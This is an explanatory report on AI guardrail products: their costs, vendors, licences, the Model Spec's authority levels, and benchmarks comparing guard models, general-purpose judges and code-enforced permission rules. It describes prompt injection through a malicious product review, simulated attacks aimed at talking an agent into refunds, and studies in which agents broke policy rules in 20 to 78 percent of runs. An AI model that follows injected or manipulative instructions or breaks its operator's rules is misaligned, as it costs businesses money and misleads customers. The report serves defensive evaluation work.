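Suppose the classifier costs 1 unit per message, the reasoning model costs 100, and the classifier sends 2% of messages to the reasoning model. The average cost is then 3 units per message, compared with 100 for sending everything to the reasoning model, but the system loses some accuracy. If the classifier selects 95% of real violations and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall.

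Even with this arrangement, the checks can use a lot of compute. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, 16% means about 19 units of compute on checks for every 100 on everything else. The 16% figure was the top of a range and may reflect the strict policies OpenAI uses at launch, so the usual share could be much lower.

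To spare users the wait, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel and steps in later if it finds a problem.

A company with OpenAI's traffic can justify this system because one classifier for dangerous biology protects every product it sells. The shop's refund rule applies only to the shop, so somebody would have to build a separate first stage for it or pay for a reasoning model to read every reply. Scale therefore gives providers a large advantage in detecting harms that concern all customers, and a much smaller one in enforcing each customer's own policy.

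### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the testing startup Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million. It began as an open-source project in 2024, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*, and OpenAI says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools.

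A developer writes test prompts, expected results and marking criteria in a file, and Promptfoo runs the tests and compares the results with the criteria. It can also simulate attacks, so the shop could test hundreds of ways of persuading the agent to give a refund before any customer tries them.

The purchase of Promptfoo gave OpenAI tests that look for faults before release, not a new guard model that acts while an agent is working. OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, to check for data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour that breaks company policy. Frontier would also keep records of the tests for auditors. Gartner says a guardian agent product should include continuous evaluation, so the deal would bring OpenAI closer to offering a complete one.

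OpenAI may go further into security. According to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, it was in early talks in October 2026 to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, and is trying to develop a substantial cybersecurity business. Even if it doesn't buy the firm, OpenAI could end up competing with the large security companies that have been buying guardrail startups.

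### Which limits the provider keeps and which the customer can change

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits.

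The 2025 version set out the order of authority in detail, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it fundamentally unchanged in the new one. From strongest to weakest, the levels are:

- *Root* rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping with catastrophic harm.
- *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or for younger users.
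- *Developer* instructions come from the company that builds the application, such as the shop.
- *User* instructions come from the person using it.
- *Guidelines* are defaults, such as avoiding swearing, that the context alone can change.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the first two levels hard rules. Many of the Spec's other provisions are defaults. A customer can change the model's tone or have it argue from a particular point of view, but can't have it help someone build a bomb. The shop's ban on promising refunds before an inspection is a developer instruction, so the model should follow the ban even if a buyer tells the agent to ignore it.

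The two sets of limits protect different people. OpenAI's goals in the 2025 Spec included preventing serious harm and protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. If the agent refunds a kettle that nobody has inspected, the shop loses the money, but the public is no worse off and OpenAI is unlikely to be blamed. OpenAI therefore has good reason to let the shop set a refund rule but little reason to write or test one. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI models for cybersecurity. A provider's decision to admit a customer does not make that customer ready to use the model, so the customer still needs its own guardrails.

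A developer instruction is also weaker than a guardrail, because the model may not follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In its introduction to the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft calls instructions in prompts useful but unenforceable, because they reach the model in the same stream as users' messages and possibly an attacker's text.

The new Spec does require more of agents. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a model about to book a business trip must propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then stay within those limits even if exceeding them would benefit the user. A company that can't tolerate a mistake would still want a permission rule on the payment card.

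A provider's limits sometimes obstruct customers, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters for models that Azure sells in Foundry, and they can't turn off Google's filter for child sexual abuse material at all. Few customers would object to Google's filter, but a hospital or a security team might well need an exception to other limits. A separate guardrail can't provide one, because it can only add to the provider's restrictions.

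### Objections and the providers' replies

The demand for a neutral layer comes mainly from companies whose agents work across several platforms, because each provider controls only its own. Amazon's and Google's guardrails can also check text from other clouds, which partly solves this problem. But a company that runs its agent on Microsoft's cloud and checks it with Google's filter still has two suppliers and sends its customers' messages to both.

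Microsoft's reply is the Agent Control Specification, published under an open licence. A company writes one file that sets where checks happen and which policy applies at each point. In Microsoft's example, the policy stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, and it gives the same verdict in programs written in two programming languages. This makes the rules easier to move between platforms, but any classifier they rely on is a separate component that the company might have to replace when it moves.

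Critics also object that a provider should not judge its own product. A guardrail that reports many violations by the provider's model makes the model look worse, so the provider has some reason to prefer one that reports fewer. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for its Model Spec, and Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* covers a guardrail from one of OpenAI's rivals. Customers can therefore run tests themselves, which is more useful than any promise of neutrality. OpenAI would still decide which features Promptfoo's team builds next. Buying from another company doesn't remove the problem, since guards from every kind of developer tend to do best on that developer's own tests.

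A provider can also change its terms. The October revision of the Model Spec followed another in August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It moved the principle on controlling an agent's side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user's explicit instruction can override it. The practical effect may be small, because users already had a lot of control over what an agent did, but a business that relied on the old rule had no say in the change.

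OpenAI replies that it publishes the Spec and a log of changes, so customers can see what changed. AWS lets customers save versions of a guardrail, which preserves their settings but may not stop AWS from updating the underlying filters. A customer that depends on a particular limit can state it in its own instructions or enforce it with a permission rule, and rerun its tests whenever the provider changes the model.

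## The case that open-weight guard models will make detection cheap

Amazon and Google charge for their filters, but a company can also download a guard model for free and run it itself. The argument that this will make detection cheap is that the free models are capable, companies can run them wherever they keep sensitive data instead of sending messages to another supplier, and other suppliers can build them into their own products. Competition should then push the price of detection down towards the cost of the computing, and companies that sell guards will have to earn their money from something else.

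### The models on offer

Meta's newest guard, Llama Guard 4, came out in April 2025 and judges both text and images. It covers 14 fixed categories, from violent crime to false information about elections, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Most newer guards also accept a customer's own rules. IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026, according to the model directory LLM Reference. It can judge text against any criterion written in ordinary language and check an agent's tool calls against the tools the agent has, according to *GraniteGuardian*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard that combines two earlier ones, one for images and one for custom policies.

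| Model | Maker | Licence | Parameters | Languages | Customer's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Community License | 12 billion | 8 | No, 14 fixed categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Up to 119 | No, fixed categories |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | Apache 2.0 | 8 billion | Not listed | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | OpenMDW 1.1 and Google's Gemma terms | 4 billion | 12 | Yes |
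| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | 21 or 117 billion | Not listed | Yes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Apache 2.0 | 3 billion | Not listed | Yes, as a yes-or-no question |

A model's size is only a rough guide to its running costs. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

These models' accuracy varies by language and policy. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of violations in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless replies. In seven other languages, it caught 43%, with fewer false alarms. In NVIDIA's tests on policies for five settings, Nemotron 3.5 scored from 0.72 for game development to 1.00 for Arabic lessons. When it reasoned before answering, its score for game development rose to 0.83, but its score for film production fell from 0.86 to 0.73. Buyers would have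 to test the model with and without reasoning on their own policies, especially as guards often do worse on policies that the guards' developers didn't write.

### Why the makers give them away

Most makers of free guard models have other products that the models help them sell. IBM, for example, gives away its Granite models and sells support and tools for running them through watsonx, its AI platform, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI. It released Granite Guardian 4.1 alongside language, speech and vision models, and IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents guardrails as one part of a larger business system. A company that uses all of these models is more likely to want IBM's help.

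NVIDIA optimises its guards for its own processors, so a company that adopts one has some reason to choose NVIDIA hardware. Mistral AI built Shieldstral on Forge, its platform for training custom models, and its announcement of the free guard also advertises Forge. A small vendor can also give away a model and sell a related service. Superagent publishes the weights of the models behind its hosted service, according to its *Open-weight models*, and customers who don't want to run the models themselves can still pay for hosting.

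OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that it released open-weight models to widen access to AI, and that developers should have safety tools as well as capable models. The same announcement introduced prewritten policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI also benefits if fewer applications built on its models cause harm. Meta has a similar interest in making Llama models safer to use, and its licence spreads the Llama name.

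These motives affect how long a free model is likely to receive updates. IBM and NVIDIA have a reason to keep maintaining their guards because customers who use them may also buy IBM's support or NVIDIA's hardware. A company that releases a guard mainly for publicity gets most of the benefit at launch, so it has less reason to update the model afterwards.

The companies that bought guardrail startups don't seem to see free models as much of a threat. Check Point, CrowdStrike, F5, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations formed to develop and share open security tools, which NVIDIA announced in July 2026. Joining is a fairly easy way to get publicity, though, and doesn't show that any of them will release its own guard model for free.

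### Running a guard where the data already is

An open-weight guard lets a bank check messages without sending them to a guardrail supplier. Superagent says that when customers run its guards themselves, no prompts leave their network. The hardware can be modest, since Shieldstral runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and Llama Guard 4 also needs only one.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for this kind of control. Hugging Face switched to an open model, GLM 5.2, which helped it examine more than 17,000 actions from the attack. But GLM 5.2 is a general-purpose model that analysed the attack after it began, so the case is better evidence for the value of open models than for the value of guard models.

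The privacy a company gains from running its own guard depends on where its agent runs. If the shop's agent uses a model on Amazon's cloud, Amazon already receives the customers' messages, and running the guard in-house only avoids sending them to a second company. Hosting companies can also ease privacy concerns by promising not to keep data, as Cloudflare does in *llama-guard-3-8b* for its hosted copy of Llama Guard 3. The privacy argument is strongest for a hospital or bank that runs both the agent and the guard on its own machines.

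### Products built on free guards

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, used Llama Guard 3 to add guardrails to its AI gateway. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the gateway passes each prompt to Llama Guard on Cloudflare's servers before the main model receives it. For each harm category, the customer chooses whether to ignore, flag or block a violation. The gateway doesn't forward blocked prompts, so the customer doesn't pay the model provider to answer them. The gateway checks and logs replies in the same way. Cloudflare charges for the computing that the guard uses.

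Cloudflare could therefore sell a guardrail without training a guard, but its product has Llama Guard's limits. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* lists 13 of Meta's fixed categories, eight languages and a delay of about half a second per request. A second Meta model detects prompt injection. At launch Cloudflare planned to let customers create their own categories, but in August 2026 its documentation still listed only fixed ones, so the shop couldn't use the gateway's guardrails for its refund rule. Also, when a reply streams to the customer, one of Cloudflare's two interfaces logs any violation but still delivers the reply.

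Other developers train a new guard from an open general-purpose model. HaloGuard, for example, has 0.8 billion parameters and is built on an open Qwen model. It checks only prompts, and *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B* recommends combining it with separate checks on replies and tool permissions.

Mozilla.ai, a company founded by Mozilla, makes it easier to switch between guards. Its software library puts about 40 open and hosted guards or families of guards, including Amazon's and Microsoft's services, behind one interface, according to the *Guardrails* catalogue. Each returns its verdict in the same format, so a developer can try another guard without rewriting the whole application. They aren't fully interchangeable, because some return less information than others. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard gives a verdict but no score, so a customer who used to adjust a threshold would have to change the policy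 instead.

The library also makes comparisons easier. Mozilla.ai ran gpt-oss-safeguard on two tests of how often a guard flags harmless requests, and the model's false positive rates were 10% on one and 44% on the other (*gpt-oss-safeguard*). The second test, OR-Bench, uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the results also depend on the policy Mozilla.ai wrote. Even so, a company that downloaded the model and used a borrowed policy might block many legitimate requests.

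ROOST, a non-profit with $27 million in funding, supports open-source safety tools, according to McKay in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. It worked with OpenAI for months to test gpt-oss-safeguard and write instructions for developers. It also runs a community where people using open models for safety work can share methods and test results. These resources could spare a small company some of the work of learning to use a guard, although ROOST focuses on online platforms rather than business agents.

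### What ten million checks a month would cost

Suppose a company checks 10 million texts a month, each 1,000 tokens long, for a total of 10 billion tokens. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million input tokens for Llama Guard 3, and the few tokens in each verdict add almost nothing to the cost. Another host charged $0.18 per million tokens for Llama Guard 4 in April 2026, according to losclouds' *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

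Amazon charges by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. A thousand tokens of English is about 4,000 characters, or four units. The price for content filters was $0.15 per 1,000 units in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

| Paid service | Cost of 10 million checks |
|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | $1,000 |
| Hosted Llama Guard 4 | $1,800 |
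| Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare | $4,840 |
| Amazon content filters | $6,000 |
| ZeroDrift, at one cent per check | $100,000 |

ZeroDrift costs far more than the others, but it also reads the customer's policy documents and suggests corrections. The other services in the table detect fixed categories of harm, apart from Google's personal-data and attack filters. A hosted custom-policy guard can also be cheap. AI Viewer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists an April 2026 price of $0.075 per million input tokens, or $750 for 10 billion. A policy that adds 500 tokens to each check raises the cost to $1,125, plus a charge for the model's reasoning output.

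For rented hardware, the consultancy Metal Toad says that Amazon charges $0.0785 per minute for each unit of capacity that runs a customer's own model. One unit costs about $3,438 for a 730-hour month. The rest of this estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose Llama Guard 3 needs two units, which can handle up to 30 million checks a month, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 20 hours a month on updates, tests and faults. The monthly cost is then

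2 × $3,438 + 20 × $100 ≈ $8,880

At 10 million checks a month, running the guard on rented hardware costs nearly twice as much as using Cloudflare and almost nine times as much as using Google. Dividing the monthly cost of $8,880 by Cloudflare's price of $484 per million checks gives a break-even volume of about 18 million checks a month. Against Amazon's content filters, it is about 15 million. The company never breaks even against Google, because each extra 30 million checks requires another $6,880 of hardware, or about $229 per million checks, while Google charges $100.

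If the company could rent a processor with the same capacity for $2 an hour, the monthly cost would fall to $3,460, more than half of it for staff time. The break-even volume would be about 7 million checks against Cloudflare and 49 million against Google, a volume that would need two processors. A company might want a spare processor if a failed guard stops its agent from working, and that would raise these figures.

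Most companies with modest traffic would therefore save little or nothing by running a guard model themselves, unless they already own suitable hardware. They can still benefit from open weights because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

The evidence on whether competition lowers prices is mixed. Amazon cut the price of content filters by 80% and denied topics by 85% in December 2024, a year after the first Llama Guard appeared, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). The announcement doesn't attribute the cuts to free models. The content-filter price was the same 17 months later, although Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and IBM had released new guards in the meantime. Amazon also charges more in some places. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists a European price of about €0.26 per 1,000 units, at which the 10 million checks would cost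 roughly €10,300.

Hosts charge different prices for the same free model. Llama Guard 3 costs between $0.20 and $0.48 per million input tokens, according to LLM Reference's *Llama Guard 3 8B on Cloudflare Workers AI*. Cloudflare charges only $0.282 per million input tokens for Llama 3, a general-purpose model of the same size, according to a Cloudflare price list. Free weights seem to limit what a host can charge for basic detection, but they haven't pushed every price down to the cost of computing.

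### Licences and models that nobody updates

Four of the six model families in the table use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use, change and sell the models with few conditions. Llama Guard 4's licence has more conditions. A company that builds the model into a product must display "Built with Llama", and if it uses the model to train another one for release, the new model's name must start with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out also need separate permission from Meta. The other conditions apply even to startups that sell guardrails built on the model.

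NVIDIA's guard is harder for a lawyer to approve because NVIDIA built it on a Google model, so users have to follow Google's terms and list of prohibited uses as well as NVIDIA's licence. The software around the weights can also have different terms. According to NVIDIA's *Safety & Security Subcard*, the company's ready-made package for running the previous Nemotron guard came under an evaluation licence.

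ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is true of the copies people already have, because Apache 2.0 doesn't let OpenAI revoke the licence at will. But OpenAI has no duty to improve the model, which it released as a research preview.

Companies can go on using an old guard for years. Cloudflare still used Llama Guard 3 more than a year after Meta released its successor. The price tracker CloudPrice marks Llama Guard 3 as deprecated, although that label isn't Meta's own. It still counts about 131,000 downloads of the model in 30 days. An old model keeps working, but attackers find new ways around it and its knowledge goes out of date. Meta warns, for example, that judging false claims about elections may require current facts. With a custom-policy guard, the customer can add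 new rules and facts to the policy, but this won't necessarily protect the guard against a new kind of attack.

### What free weights leave out, and what customers pay for

A customer who downloads a guard has to keep it up to date. AWS updates its guardrails automatically, although it advises customers to keep testing them. A company with its own copy of Llama Guard has to collect examples of new attacks and retrain the model, or wait for Meta to release another. The company also has to adapt the model to its own work. NVIDIA says developers need to test its guard on data from their own application before using it.

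A supplier can supplement a free model with some of the evidence that auditors want, as Cloudflare does with its logs. Someone running only the weights would have to build the logging, decide how long to keep the records and be able to explain them to an auditor. The 20 hours of staff time in the cost estimate may not cover this work.

Paying a supplier may not give a company someone to hold responsible. Meta provides Llama Guard 4 without a warranty and requires users to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their use. ZeroDrift charges for its checks, but it told SiliconANGLE that it guarantees nothing either. IBM advertises intellectual property protection with its Granite models, which might help with a copyright claim but not with an unauthorised refund. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a company whose guard fails to catch a similar mistake would probably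 have to pay its customers too, even if it could later recover money from a supplier.

The evidence that customers pay is clearest for convenience and for broad security products. Cloudflare and several other hosts sell access to Llama Guard 3 even though anyone can download it, and they probably wouldn't keep offering it if nobody paid. Customers also pay for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS suite, but its revenue figure doesn't show how much they spend on fresh attack data, support or audit records.

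There is much less evidence that customers will pay for any of these services separately. IBM's offer of support shows that it expects some demand, but not how many customers buy help with Granite Guardian in particular. Few respondents in Check Point's survey both enforced and audited their AI security policies, so many companies that could use audit records may not yet have a budget for them. Hugging Face recorded about 155,000 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in a month and 7,400 of Nemotron 3.5, but one company's automated systems can download the same model many times, and downloads don't show whether anyone paid for support.

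## The case for general-purpose models and fixed permission rules instead

A company might not need a specialised guard model, paid or free. It could ask a strong general-purpose model whether a message breaks a rule, and might get an equally good answer. Many company rules also concern amounts, dates and recipients, which ordinary code can check exactly. If both arguments hold, specialised guard models have only a small lasting role.

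### General-purpose models against specialised products in 2025

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six general-purpose models with five specialised products. The test, called BELLS, ran in January and February 2025, so every model in it is now old. The title refers to an observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

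The test had 990 plain prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. The researchers also created more than 5,000 disguised prompts. Some used simple codes, some wrapped the request in a story, and a few came from an AI attacker that refined its wording by trial and error. The general-purpose models received only a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, without explanation. The score was

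¼ × disguised prompts caught + ¼ × plain harmful prompts caught + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A system that never flagged anything would therefore score 0.5. The general-purpose models scored between 0.825 and 0.926, with GPT-4 highest, and the specialised products scored between 0.646 and 0.820. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was an older general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt.

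LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard caught fewer than 5% of plain harmful requests in the comparison, but they mainly look for attempts to manipulate a model, and a plain question about making a bomb is not one. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that customers need protection from both manipulation and plain harmful requests. They also tested Llama Guard 4, which is meant for plain harmful content. It caught about 63% of such requests, averaged over the 11 harm categories, compared with 85% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had a small advantage because it made the first labels for the test, although people then reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts.

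### Newer tests of harmful content and agent runs

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and reversed part of the earlier result. On plain harmful requests, the specialised Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% and the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both had almost no false alarms, and specialised guards typically ran about five times as fast.

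General-purpose models still handled disguised requests better, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On harmless requests written like attacks, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Some companies might accept blocking such requests anyway, since ordinary customers rarely send encoded messages.

At detecting prompt injection, however, a specialised model did better than the general-purpose ones. PIGuard, a small dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. But the general-purpose models were asked about harm, with no mention of injected instructions, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

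*BELLS-O* did not test agents carrying out tasks. In January 2026, *AgentDoG* found that general-purpose models judged agent runs much better than existing guards did. It suggested that general-purpose models are better at following an unfamiliar task definition, and that most guards had never been trained on such runs.

Later results suggest that the missing training mattered a lot. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 systems on 7,369 agent runs from six test sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average F1 of the general-purpose models, at 84.2 out of 100. Among the guard models, Llama Guard 4 scored 42.2, AgentDoG 79.7, and the paper's own guard, also called RePolicy, 88.2. That guard has only 4 billion parameters, and its base model scored 58.5 before training. Its lead over Claude is less certain, because it could look up detailed policies while the general-purpose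 models received a shared safety instruction.

### Which is better at applying a company's policy

Most of these tests concern harms that any company would recognise. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply companies' own written rules. It uses 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contain independent rules, the next add exceptions and conditions, and the hardest express similar rules in invented terms that no model could have learned in training. The table shows how often each model identified all the broken rules and no others.

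| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When given the whole policy at once, OpenAI's guard almost never found the right set of rules if the rules had exceptions. It nearly caught up when it judged one rule at a time, with any related exceptions attached. But someone has to organise the policy that way first, and the guard then has to run about 29 times per conversation for an average policy with exceptions.

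Each conversation breaks about six rules, and a model that misses any of them gets no credit. The test may slightly favour general-purpose models, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the policies and helped label the answers.

Another test found almost no difference between specialised guards and general-purpose models. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One developed a guard called AdaGuard, which is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' guard of the same name. On policies it had not seen in training, AdaGuard scored an F1 of 88.2, against 88.8 for Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google with 26 billion parameters. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 86.7, less than a point above the general-purpose model it came from. OpenAI's own test had shown a gain of nearly 14 points for the larger version, so the value of guard training evidently depends a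 lot on the test.

Training a guard for a single application can still help. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guards with 1 billion parameters for two internal tools at the bank JPMorgan Chase, using real harmless questions and AI-written violations. They tested the guards on real questions labelled by people. The guard for prompt injection had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with a written prompt. For off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot, the guard scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45.

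The off-topic test had only 200 questions, and GPT-5.2 classified 72% of them correctly, a lower score than it would have got by never flagging anything. The prompt evidently lacked a clear explanation of what the bank considered off-topic. Another language model had written it, so an employee who knew the chatbot might have written a better one.

General-purpose models also sometimes refuse to judge harmful text. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the *SafePyramid* cases when given whole policies, compared with 0.5% for the larger OpenAI guard. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models from their test because content filters blocked the inputs. However, they found most specialised models too limited to judge whatever criteria a customer chooses.

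### What program code can enforce

Code can check a rule without judgment when the rule depends only on recorded facts. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied such checks, which they call symbolic guardrails, in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. The term covers permission rules, fixed confirmation screens and prewritten replies.

The researchers first reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found that 61% had no stated safety or security requirements. Another 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". A programmer cannot turn such a goal into code until someone defines "unsafe".

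The researchers then examined requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. The medical test had no safety policy, so they had language models write one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly comparing the details of a tool call with existing records. One airline rule, for example, forbids cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown part of it.

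Hong and colleagues tested whether agents would obey these requirements without code enforcing them. They put the full policy in each agent's instructions and counted the runs that broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. They then repeated the tasks with code checking each tool call.

| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Runs that broke one without code | Tasks completed without code | Tasks completed with code |
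|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without checks in code, between 20% and 78% of runs broke such a rule, depending on the setting. The rate was highest in medical tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent and the agent had only general tools for sending web requests. Giving the agent eight narrower tools lowered that rate to 62%, still without checks. GPT-5 broke far fewer airline rules than GPT-4o, and current models would probably break fewer still. But a company may not want to rely on that when a single wrong payment can be expensive.

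By design, the code stopped every violation it was written to detect. More surprisingly, the agents did not complete fewer tasks. When the code blocked a tool call, it returned an error message identifying the broken rule, and the agent could try something else. The improvements for the in-car and medical agents were statistically significant. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so GPT-5's gain there amounts to one extra task.

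Code could not enforce the remaining 26% of requirements, which included speaking in a neutral tone, not inventing information, and interpreting what a customer meant. One airline rule says the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". That would be exact but would frustrate a customer who asks to be "paid back for the hotel".

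### A ten-rule refund policy

Suppose the online shop gives its agent these ten rules.

| | Rule | Who or what decides | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay refunds only to the original payment method | Code | Payment record |
| 2 | Never refund more than the customer paid | Code | Order total and earlier refunds |
| 3 | Refund only the account that placed the order | Code | Login and order record |
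| 4 | Accept requests only within 30 days of delivery | Code | Delivery date |
| 5 | Refund damaged goods only after an inspection confirms the damage | Code | Inspection record |
| 6 | Do not promise a refund before the inspection | Language check | Reply and inspection record |
| 7 | Do not mislead customers about the refund terms | Language check | Reply and written terms |
| 8 | Do not accuse customers of causing the damage | Language check | Reply |
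| 9 | Get approval for refunds above $500 | Manager | Amount and case history |
| 10 | Waive the 30-day limit for serious illness or bereavement | Manager | Customer's explanation |

Code can combine the first five rules into one condition on the refund tool. If a malicious product review leads the agent to try to send the kettle refund to a stranger's account, rule 1 stops the payment.

Rule 5 is less secure than it looks because it depends on the recorded reason for the return, which the agent probably fills in after reading the customer's message. If the agent mistakenly enters "unwanted" for a damaged kettle, the code will skip the inspection. The shop could require an inspection for every return, which costs more, or have a model compare the recorded reason with the message.

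Rules 6 to 8 concern what the agent writes. If it tells the customer "You'll have your money by Friday", it makes no tool call, so the refund code has nothing to block. The Air Canada chatbot made this kind of mistake, and even perfect payment rules would not have prevented it. The shop could reduce the risk by sending a prewritten reply to refund requests, but customers ask follow-up questions, and a model still has to judge the agent's answers to those.

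The last two rules need a person, although software can refer cases to the manager. Code can hold any refund above $500 until the manager approves it. Rule 10 needs a model to recognise that a customer is describing a bereavement, and a way for the manager to override the date check in rule 4. If too many cases reach the manager, the approvals may become meaningless. South warns that people facing thousands of agent requests may start approving them by reflex.

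So code handles half of the rules and most of the ways the agent could lose money directly, which supports starting with code. The three language rules still need a model, but they don't require a specialised one.

### When a cheaper guard is worth having

The main argument for a specialised model here is cost, which depends on how many replies the shop checks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, puts the cost of 1,000 judgments at $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.044 for Jev, a specialised judging model. Jev was 1.7 percentage points less accurate but answered in 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

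If the shop checks 20,000 replies a month for all three rules at once, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $244 at that rate and Jev less than $1. Most shops would pay the difference to avoid testing and maintaining another model. At 10 million replies a month, the bills would be about $122,000 and $440, and the specialised model would look much more attractive. These are rough estimates, because a refund policy and a conversation may be longer than the texts in the study.

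A small general-purpose model could remove most of that saving. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared Haiku 5.5 with Kev-4B, a small specialised judge. Haiku cost $0.07 to $0.29 per 1,000 judgments, or $700 to $2,900 for ten million. That was only two to four times as much as Kev-4B's basic method, and Haiku was more accurate on all five tests that compared the two.

Small guards can also be slower than larger models. In the Capital One test, AdaGuard took an average of 7.5 seconds when it could choose whether to reason, while the much larger Gemma 4 took 3.9. AdaGuard wrote more than five times as many tokens before giving its verdicts. Without reasoning, it took 2.6 seconds, but its F1 fell to 86.6.

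### Whether the guard shares the main model's mistakes

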